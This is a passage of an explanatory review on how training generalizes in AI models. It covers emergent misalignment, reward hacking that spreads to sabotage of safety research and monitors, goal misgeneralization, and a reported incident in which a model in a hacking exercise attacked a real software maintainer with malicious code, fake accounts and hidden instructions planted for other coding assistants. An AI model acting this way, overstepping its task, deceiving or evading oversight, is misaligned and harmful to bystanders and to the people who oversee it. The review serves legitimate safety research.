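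It is less obvious why a broad rule should fit the medical data better than why it might need a smaller change. One suggestion is that the narrow rule needs a filter to detect medical questions, and that the filter's occasional failures add a lot to the loss. Suppose a broadly harmful model gives every harmful training answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A narrow model gives 60% on most questions, but its filter misses 5% of them, and it gives those answers 0.1%. Its average probability is higher, at 57%, but its loss is also higher, at 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91, or about 0.83.

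One objection is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and a filter could misclassify some other questions as medical without making the model praise Hitler. The experiments show that the general solution fits better, but they don't explain why.

"Simple" here means that the general solution is a small change to a model that has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. There is no evidence that it would be a small change to a network with random weights. In Hutter's notation, the closest analogue is K(y|x), where x is the pretrained model. The explanation therefore works only if pretraining left the model with some compact way to be harmful in general.

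In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to reach a less harmful solution without a penalty. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects. With 24 test questions, such pairs differed in behaviour by up to 19 points out of 100, but with 200 or more questions the largest differences were about 1 to 4 points. Across these runs, the better a model fitted the bad advice, the worse it generally behaved on other subjects. This agrees with the efficiency account, though it covers only one model and one dataset.

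### The persona account

An alternative explanation is that fine-tuning on bad answers might make the model more likely to speak as one of the bad characters it learned to imitate in pretraining. Text on the web includes the words of heroes, villains, experts and satirists, and a model has to imitate them all to predict that text well.

The main evidence is from OpenAI researchers, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their search had three steps:

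1. They recorded the activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
2. They added each feature artificially to the original GPT-4o and checked whether its answers became misaligned. Ten features had the strongest effect.
3. They subtracted these ten from the misaligned models and checked whether the answers improved.

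The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", responds most in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

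Reasoning models sometimes named such characters outright. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and in its written reasoning the model occasionally adopted a "bad boy" persona or called itself "AntiGPT". Misalignment spread even though the model received only a score for its own answers. This rules out the simple explanation that misalignment spreads only through supervised fine-tuning, where the example answers might carry subtle traces of the misaligned model that wrote them.

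Later work found similar features in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and found that adding a single feature could make them give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This shows what the features respond to, but showing that such stories cause emergent misalignment would require pretraining a model without them.

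### One explanation at two levels

The efficiency and persona accounts mostly explain different things. Efficiency explains why training selects the general solution, and personas describe what that solution consists of inside the model. If pretraining has already produced a feature for harmful characters, a small increase in its activity makes bad medical advice more probable, along with everything else such characters say. To give bad advice only about medicine, the model would have to learn something new. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar, that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" and may tap into a representation the model already has.

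*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model existed, and presents them as the mechanism that makes the broad solution easy to reach. Most earlier work identified the relevant features by examining models that had already become misaligned, which leaves open whether those features caused the misalignment or only described it.

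The efficiency account could be right even if the persona account is wrong, because a model might have an efficient general direction for "harmful" that has little to do with characters. The evidence for one dominant character is also mixed. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets led to different patterns of misbehaviour, and that none of these patterns matched the effect of any single feature. For example, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

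Another possibility is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish this from a shift towards bad characters. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires as before whenever it plays a given character. If the model's default assistant still became harmful, the shift would not require this damage.

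### Uneven spread

Neither account yet predicts which questions a misaligned model will answer badly. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model's average harmlessness score ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question.

Some of this variation was predictable before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, and used a simple linear method to predict how harmless its answers would be after fine-tuning. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. The pretrained model's scores on the same questions, before any training as an assistant, also correlated with the later scores, at about 0.3 on average. Part of what looks like newly learned misbehaviour may therefore have been there since pretraining.

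They also compared the test questions with the questions in the fine-tuning data. Where the model represented the two similarly, fine-tuning tended to change its internal responses to them in similar ways. In one layer, the overlap between their representations accounted for about 84% of the variation in how well the changes on training questions matched those on test questions, compared with 3% for an overlap with random directions. In a later layer, it accounted for only 26%. This resembles Cheng and colleagues' theory of transfer between reasoning tasks, in which training on one problem affects another in proportion to how similarly the model represents them.

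One of Zhang and colleagues' datasets contained real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on answers that users had voted down produced broad misalignment, as expected, but so did training on the highest-rated answers, to a lesser degree. Some of the misalignment may therefore come from forgetting rather than from bad examples. In forgetting, any further training weakens earlier safety training. This can't be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues' model stayed normal after training on 6,000 examples of secure code.

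Safety behaviour can also weaken across domains without any malicious examples. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 7 billion weights to stop refusing requests about a single subject, then measured refusals in seven areas, including privacy, bias and medical or legal advice. Refusals also fell in untargeted areas. They fell more in other areas when the training removed refusals about safety than when it removed refusals about cybersecurity. The areas most at risk were those the model represented most like the target in its early layers.

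Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but a model that refuses less is closer to the jailbroken model that Betley and colleagues used for comparison than to one that volunteers murder advice. The results from Mushtaq and colleagues do support the more general point that the model's representations, not the labels people give to subjects, determine how far a change spreads.

### What should count as broad misalignment?

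In most of these studies, another language model judges whether an answer is misaligned. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that this method counts too much. It distinguishes three levels of generalization, using a model trained on risky financial advice as an example:

1. The model gives risky advice when asked about money.
2. It gives risky financial advice in reply to open questions such as "What is your wish?"
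3. It expresses hostility to humans whatever the subject.

The essay argues that misalignment should be called emergent only when it reflects a general change in the model's character. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on ordinary datasets, and the usual judge marked many of the resulting answers as misaligned for other reasons. A model trained on fiction answered a question about scuba safety in the style of a rambling story. Models trained to produce database queries or structured data answered personal questions in those formats. Another model, apparently out of ignorance, said it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. When the researchers described the training data to the judge and told it to look only for a general change of character, it marked fewer answers as misaligned. At most, traces of misalignment remained in the models trained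 on finance and fiction data.

One of the original study's authors replied that the team had refined its judge by hand for GPT-4o and had already excluded answers that consisted of irrelevant code. The author added that a few clear cases are enough to show that emergent misalignment exists, but that researchers who claim one dataset causes more of it than another must rule out ordinary carry-over as the explanation.

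That distinction seems right, and it leaves the original finding intact, since a wish to enslave humans is clearly not a programming habit. Comparisons of how much misalignment different datasets cause are less reliable. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time, compared with 5.9% for models trained on insecure code. But many test questions invite advice, such as how to make money quickly, so a habit of giving bad advice would raise the score more easily than a habit of writing bad code. Narrow training data that doesn't overlap with the test questions in this way, such as the evil numbers, provides a cleaner test.

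### Does cheating in training spread?

Developers don't deliberately train their products on bad medical advice, but they do use reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Models sometimes learn to cheat on these tasks, which is called reward hacking. For instance, a model might end the program before any test runs, so that no test can fail. If learning to cheat has the same effect as training on insecure code, a developer could produce a broadly misaligned model by accident.

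Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to be aligned. The tasks came from the company's real training process, and the researchers had first told the models about possible cheats, either in the prompt or through artificial documents.

Attempts to repeat this with other models have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used openly available models. Nearly all of them learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, even though it also said not to use them. The table gives results for three of the most misaligned runs with such prompts, and for every run that learned to cheat from artificial documents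 alone. In one test, a model can frame a colleague to gain influence, and in the other, it can sabotage a system that would monitor it.

| Model and source of knowledge | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents (two runs) | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% | 4%, 10% |
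| Olmo 32B, documents (two runs) | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% | 9%, 15% |

The highest average score was 12.8%, and 84% of it came from one test, framing a colleague. Two of the six tests contributed nothing. A comparison model that could not cheat also drifted towards misalignment, so cheating may not explain the whole score. Golechha and colleagues describe the cheating as consistent and the misalignment as inconsistent.

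*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) provides a clearer replication. Jose and Stastny gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions failed and the model had to cheat to pass. Across several training runs, misalignment rose as cheating appeared, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

In other experiments, misbehaviour spread little or not at all. Wang and colleagues' model, trained to cheat on real programming tasks, gave no misaligned answers on their main test, although it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature also became more active. Another study trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide variety of programming tasks and let them find the cheats for themselves. The models also cheated in new environments, mainly programming ones,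 but their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples did make both models broadly misaligned.

One difference is that the models in the last study had never been told about the cheats. A prompt or document that describes "reward hacking" may lead a model to treat it as a single trait with a bad reputation, while a model that discovers dozens of separate tricks may learn only the tricks. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the variety of tasks and the choice of models also differed. Published results may also overstate the risk, since some researchers say earlier private attempts failed and were never published.

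### Limiting the spread

The quickest remedy is more training on good examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on secure code, and after 35 steps only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. It makes sense that a small change can reverse the general harmfulness if a small change caused it.

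But a model that passes the usual tests may still misbehave in contexts that resemble its bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked it the standard questions with no special instructions, and again with an instruction to write its answer inside a Python template. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

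| Model and instructions | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no instructions | Under 0.4% | Under 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, Python template | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, no instructions | Under 2.1% | Under 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, Python template | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Another dataset contained recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. After training on a version where a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user who was bored on a road trip. Similarly, a model trained on insecure code could still misbehave when a question contained programming cues, even after further training on 10,000 good examples.

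These results fit the efficiency account if we add that good examples penalize a model for being harmful everywhere, so it learns when to be harmful. Within those contexts, its harmful behaviour still extends well beyond what the training data covers. The same check would be useful for Soligo, Turner and colleagues' narrow model, which scored 0% on general questions. Adding medical cues to those questions would show whether the model had learned only to give bad medical advice or to be harmful whenever medicine comes up.

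Another approach, inoculation prompting, changes what the bad behaviour implies during training. Developers add an instruction that permits or requests the behaviour, such as a statement that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model can then cheat without becoming an assistant that disobeys, much as Betley and colleagues' teaching data prevented misalignment on their tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation prompting the most reliable remedy they tried. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with such prompts still cheated but were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat.

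The method has limits. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their models. Researchers at Anthropic note that an effective prompt can be hard to choose in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompt can become a trigger. After training, instructions with a similar form brought out misaligned behaviour, even if they had the opposite meaning. The teaching data also left a trigger in GPT-4.1, which became misaligned when a question mentioned educational purposes. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to how developers use the method.

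Jose and Stastny tried to make the permission permanent, so that developers would not have to add it to every prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix flaws. The model seemed to adopt this view, since it praised reward hacking, defended the view in debates, and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than models that had never seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

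Documents of the same kind did work when they linked reward hacking to ethical views previously unrelated to it. Models that learned to cheat then expressed those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can add a new association more easily than it can break an old one. The model already associated cheating with bad character, and what it said about cheating poorly predicted how it would generalize.

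## Do capabilities spread further than intended goals?

In emergent misalignment, bad behaviour in the training data spreads surprisingly far. But a model could also learn the wrong goal from data that contain only good behaviour, if that goal leads to the same actions as the intended one in every training case. Some researchers expect this to happen by default. They think the structure domains share helps a model's skills generalize but not its goals.

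### The argument for an asymmetry

The argument became well known in 2022 through two writers at MIRI. In June, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons for pessimism, which survives in a later version as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, then presented the asymmetry as one of the main obstacles to alignment. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the company Goodfire AI, restates the argument in terms of simplicity bias. Put together, the case runs as follows:

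1. Training adjusts a model until it does well on the training cases. This does not install the training objective in the model as its goal.
2. False beliefs and poor methods lead to failures in almost every domain, so almost any training helps to remove them.
3. Because domains share structure, the beliefs and methods that replace them are largely the same everywhere.
4. A goal that agrees with the intended one in every training case causes no failures there, so training leaves it alone. Many different goals meet this condition.
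5. After training, a capable agent keeps correcting its mistakes, because mistakes get in the way of its goals. But it judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has.
6. Far from the training data, the agent's skills therefore still work, while its goals may lead to results that nobody intended.

The Goodfire essay illustrates step 5 with two flaws that training might leave behind. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that answers involving logarithms usually start with 2. When it uses such an answer to model a suspension bridge, the results come out wrong, so it looks for the error and fixes it. Suppose it has also learned to value making people psychologically dependent on it, because this slightly raised its ratings. It may notice this desire, but no calculation will fail because of it. Whether the model gets rid of the desire depends on what else it wants.

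Soares argues that many kinds of training lead a system to good capabilities, but that having those capabilities doesn't determine its goal. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's skills begin to work far beyond its training and its alignment fails. Safeguards such as accepting shutdown would be especially fragile, because a system that resists shutdown achieves more of almost any goal.

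The transfer experiments don't fully support step 3, since training language models in one domain sometimes made them worse in others. The argument can still hold if capabilities eventually generalize well, which is all Soares claims, but these results mean the asymmetry need not appear in every model.

### The coin at the end of the level

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to jump over obstacles and avoid monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

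This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Getting stuck at the first obstacle would have been a less worrying failure. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin, whereas in reward hacking the reward itself reinforces the wrong behavior.

In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agent kept collecting far more than it could use.

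Later that year, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described further cases. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, and its score fell below zero. A harmless case involved the language model Gopher, whose prompt contained worked examples in which the model asked for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still asked an unnecessary question first.

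Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when they placed the coin at random in even a few per cent of the training levels. The fix is easy, but designers can apply it only if they have thought of the difference between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

The game-playing agents started from random weights, without any concept of what a coin is for, so "go right" was probably a simpler rule for them to learn than "find the coin". These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it will happen in language models, which have already learned a great deal about what people want when their alignment training begins.

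### Is judging easier than acting?

Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the opposite, that intended goals are likely to spread further than capabilities. Much of the evidence comes from reward models, networks that score answers roughly as a human rater would. Developers often build one by adding a small output layer to an existing language model. Reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models whose answers they score, which suggests that judging outcomes is easier than producing them.

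There are general reasons to expect a language model to understand what people want in many situations where it cannot yet do much to bring it about. Checking that a bridge has stayed up takes less skill than designing it, and most people can tell that peace is better than war without knowing how to end a war. Pretraining text is also full of human judgments, so the model sees many examples of what people value. A cautious judge can deal with uncertainty by treating unfamiliar outcomes as bad, but a system that has to achieve something difficult has no similarly simple option.

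Soares expected some of this evidence and did not find it reassuring, because answering moral questions correctly is itself a skill and should improve along with other skills, whatever the model's goals are. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but sees no reason to think a more intelligent chimpanzee would give up its hunger and eat only to spread its genes.

A reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers can also fail when a system searches hard for high scores. A weak model produces mostly ordinary answers, which the reward model scores accurately enough. A stronger model may find unusual answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

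Millidge's argument therefore makes it plausible that models will know what people want. Alignment also requires that this knowledge controls what they do.

### The dispute over evolution

The main historical evidence for the asymmetry is human evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but they evolved hunger, sexual desire and other drives that worked well enough at the time, rather than the aim of leaving descendants. People eventually went to the Moon, but once they could reason about reproduction, they also invented contraception. MIRI calls human evolution the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence.

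In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the sharp rise in human capabilities had special causes. Evolution could change only the genes that set up a brain, while the brain learned far more in one lifetime than evolution could put into genes in the same period. For most of history, nearly all of that learning was lost at death. Capabilities rose sharply once culture let people pass on what they had learned. Modern AI training has no such barrier to remove, because it adjusts the model's weights directly and each new model already learns from the accumulated text of earlier generations.

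Pope argues that AI would repeat the human jump in capabilities for the same reasons only if a developer created a learning process inside the model with an objective that ignored human values. The developer would also have to give this inner process billions of times more optimization power than the outer one and let it run unsupervised.

Pope also disputes the analogy for goals. People alive today grew up in the modern world, rather than training in the ancestral environment and then moving to a modern city. Someone who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it, guided by drives that evolution supplied. The CoinRun agent's weights, by contrast, were already fixed when the coin moved, so the two cases are less alike than they seem.

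In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that explaining one development in human history does not make evolution irrelevant to everything else. He adds that such a standard would rule out most arguments from historical examples. Pope replies in the comments that two situations can look alike but have such different causes that the outcome of one is no evidence about the other.

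Pope's account is a good reason not to predict a sudden jump in AI capabilities just because humans had one. It is a weaker objection to step 4, because the coin experiment shows, without relying on biology, that successful training can leave a goal undetermined. AI agents that work for days and write notes for their later selves also share a little of what made the human case special, since during a task they learn things that were never checked in training, though they are still far from meeting all of Pope's conditions.

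Pope makes a more modest prediction than either slogan, which is that training a model to act a certain way in certain circumstances mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. This fits the finding that misbehaviour learned in fine-tuning spreads most to questions the model represents as similar to those it was trained on. If so, alignment training on conversations may have little effect on how the model behaves in a long task that it represents quite differently.

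### Teaching principles as well as examples

If examples of good behaviour fit several goals, developers could also explain which goal they intend. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) do this by training a model on artificial documents about its specification, which sets out how its developer wants it to behave. This training comes after pretraining and before the model learns from examples of good behaviour.

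Two models given the same examples can adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. This is the closest test here of the coin problem in a language model. It supports step 4, since the examples alone did not determine what the model would value, but it also shows that developers can influence the values the examples leave open. The method substantially reduced harmful actions by models working as agents.

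OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results. Training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI changed a model's behaviour on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect faded as the tests became less similar. On realistic conversations and agent tasks, a model trained on the aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on the misaligned ones. The two studies used different documents and training, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that teaching a model principles can guide how it generalizes from later examples, but doesn't reliably produce good conduct on its own.

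A 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found wider generalization. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against deceiving its users or secretly working against them. In 26 kinds of test outside the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not recognise a situation as a test.

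Adding examples of good behaviour to other training can also fail. *Selective Generalization* (2025) finds a consistent trade-off between gaining capabilities and keeping alignment, and reports that just mixing in alignment data is not enough. Diluting bad medical advice with good advice likewise failed to stop the effects of the bad advice from spreading.

How well safety training works also depends on the type of task. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave ordinary conversational safety training to models that had learned to cheat, the models behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned on agent tasks.

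### A model that called its own attack harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

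In the worst run described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the AI attempted a supply-chain attack, which means reaching a target by tampering with software the target might use. It submitted malicious code to a real project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

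Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

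After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often kept attacking in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. Three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

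These results support Millidge's claim that good judgment generalizes, since the models usually recognised the harm when asked. They also support Soares's warning about moral questions, because the models' answers predicted their behaviour poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not examine the training itself.

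Part of the gap may exist because a question about harm makes a model consider harm, which the models often didn't do while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model might have a fairly good sense of right and wrong and still fail to apply it in the middle of a task, with the same result for the maintainer.

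The report also raises a problem for step 2, which says that training corrects false beliefs. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the person was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Less capable Claude models made these mistakes less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

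Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks, whether or not the evidence supported them. If so, training removes a false belief only when the belief lowers the reward. In a fully simulated exercise, the assumption that everyone is simulated is both true and useful, so a model that learned it there would have had little reason to unlearn it. The asymmetry would then be between errors that training penalizes and errors that it doesn't, and some false beliefs would fall in the second group along with unintended goals.

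The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour is. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, as a share of runs, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not trying in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
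| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more skilful model with the same goals might well have gone ahead. The rate rose with capability from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, as the asymmetry argument predicts.

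It then fell in Anthropic's later models, which the argument does not predict. Either their alignment training improved, or they became better at recognizing alignment tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret. The model stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it might behave differently on a real network.

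### Do human values have a short description?

The fact that several goals fit the training data doesn't by itself show that capabilities spread further than intended goals. Several rules also fit the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, but a learner with a simplicity bias still continues it with 5. The same bias would select the intended goal if that goal were much simpler than its rivals. MIRI denies that it is, arguing that capability has a fairly simple core, because good thinking exploits regularities that hold everywhere, but that alignment has no such core.

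This is plausible for a learner that starts from nothing. A full account of human values would have to cover friendship, fairness, privacy and much else, and little of that follows from physics. But a pretrained model has already learned about these things in order to predict text. The relevant measure is then how long a description of the goal has to be given the model, written K(goal | model) in Hutter's notation. This could be very short, since the description only has to refer to something the model already represents.

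Emergent misalignment suggests that such short descriptions exist, since a small change to a pretrained model can switch its character from good to bad in many domains at once. But the contrast between good and bad character is crude, and a direction that separates them may carry little information about when to abandon a task. Mythos 5, for example, pursued a legitimate task too far and did not act as if it wanted to harm programmers.

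*What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that niceness is less simple than it seems to us, and that a model's concepts may be pieced together very differently from ours and match them only in familiar cases. Evidence from separately trained models is mixed, since they agree more on broad groupings than on details. It is unclear how much detail a safe goal requires.

Even if human values have a short description, that may not be enough for a learner to adopt them, because some competing goals are short too. Suppose that raters judge 10,000 answers and make a predictable mistake on 100 of them, such as approving flattery. In those 100 cases, a model that aims at what is really good gives the raters' choice a probability of 1%, while a model that aims at whatever the raters approve gives it 99%. The two agree in the other cases, so the first model needs about 660 more bits to encode the ratings.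 A learner that minimises total description length will choose the first model only if its goal takes at least 660 fewer bits to describe. If the pretrained model represents both goals compactly, their descriptions can't differ by that much.

The Goodfire essay's main point about simplicity bias is that the intended goal does not achieve the lowest loss. The calculation exaggerates the problem in one respect, because real training makes small changes to an existing model and can stop before the model fits every mistake. Random mistakes would not cause the problem, since neither goal predicts them. But systematic mistakes favour the wrong goal, and collecting more ratings with the same flaw increases that goal's advantage. More accurate ratings would help, as would cases in which pleasing the raters and doing good require different actions, much like moving the coin during training.

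Developers can supply such cases only while they are supervising the system. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes reconciles the two sides partly by considering how much an AI system works under supervision and how much on its own. Under close supervision, people can correct a flawed goal much as a failed calculation corrects a flawed belief. An agent that works alone still gets feedback from the world on whether its methods succeed, but no longer on whether it should be using them. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic but suggests some approaches that might work.
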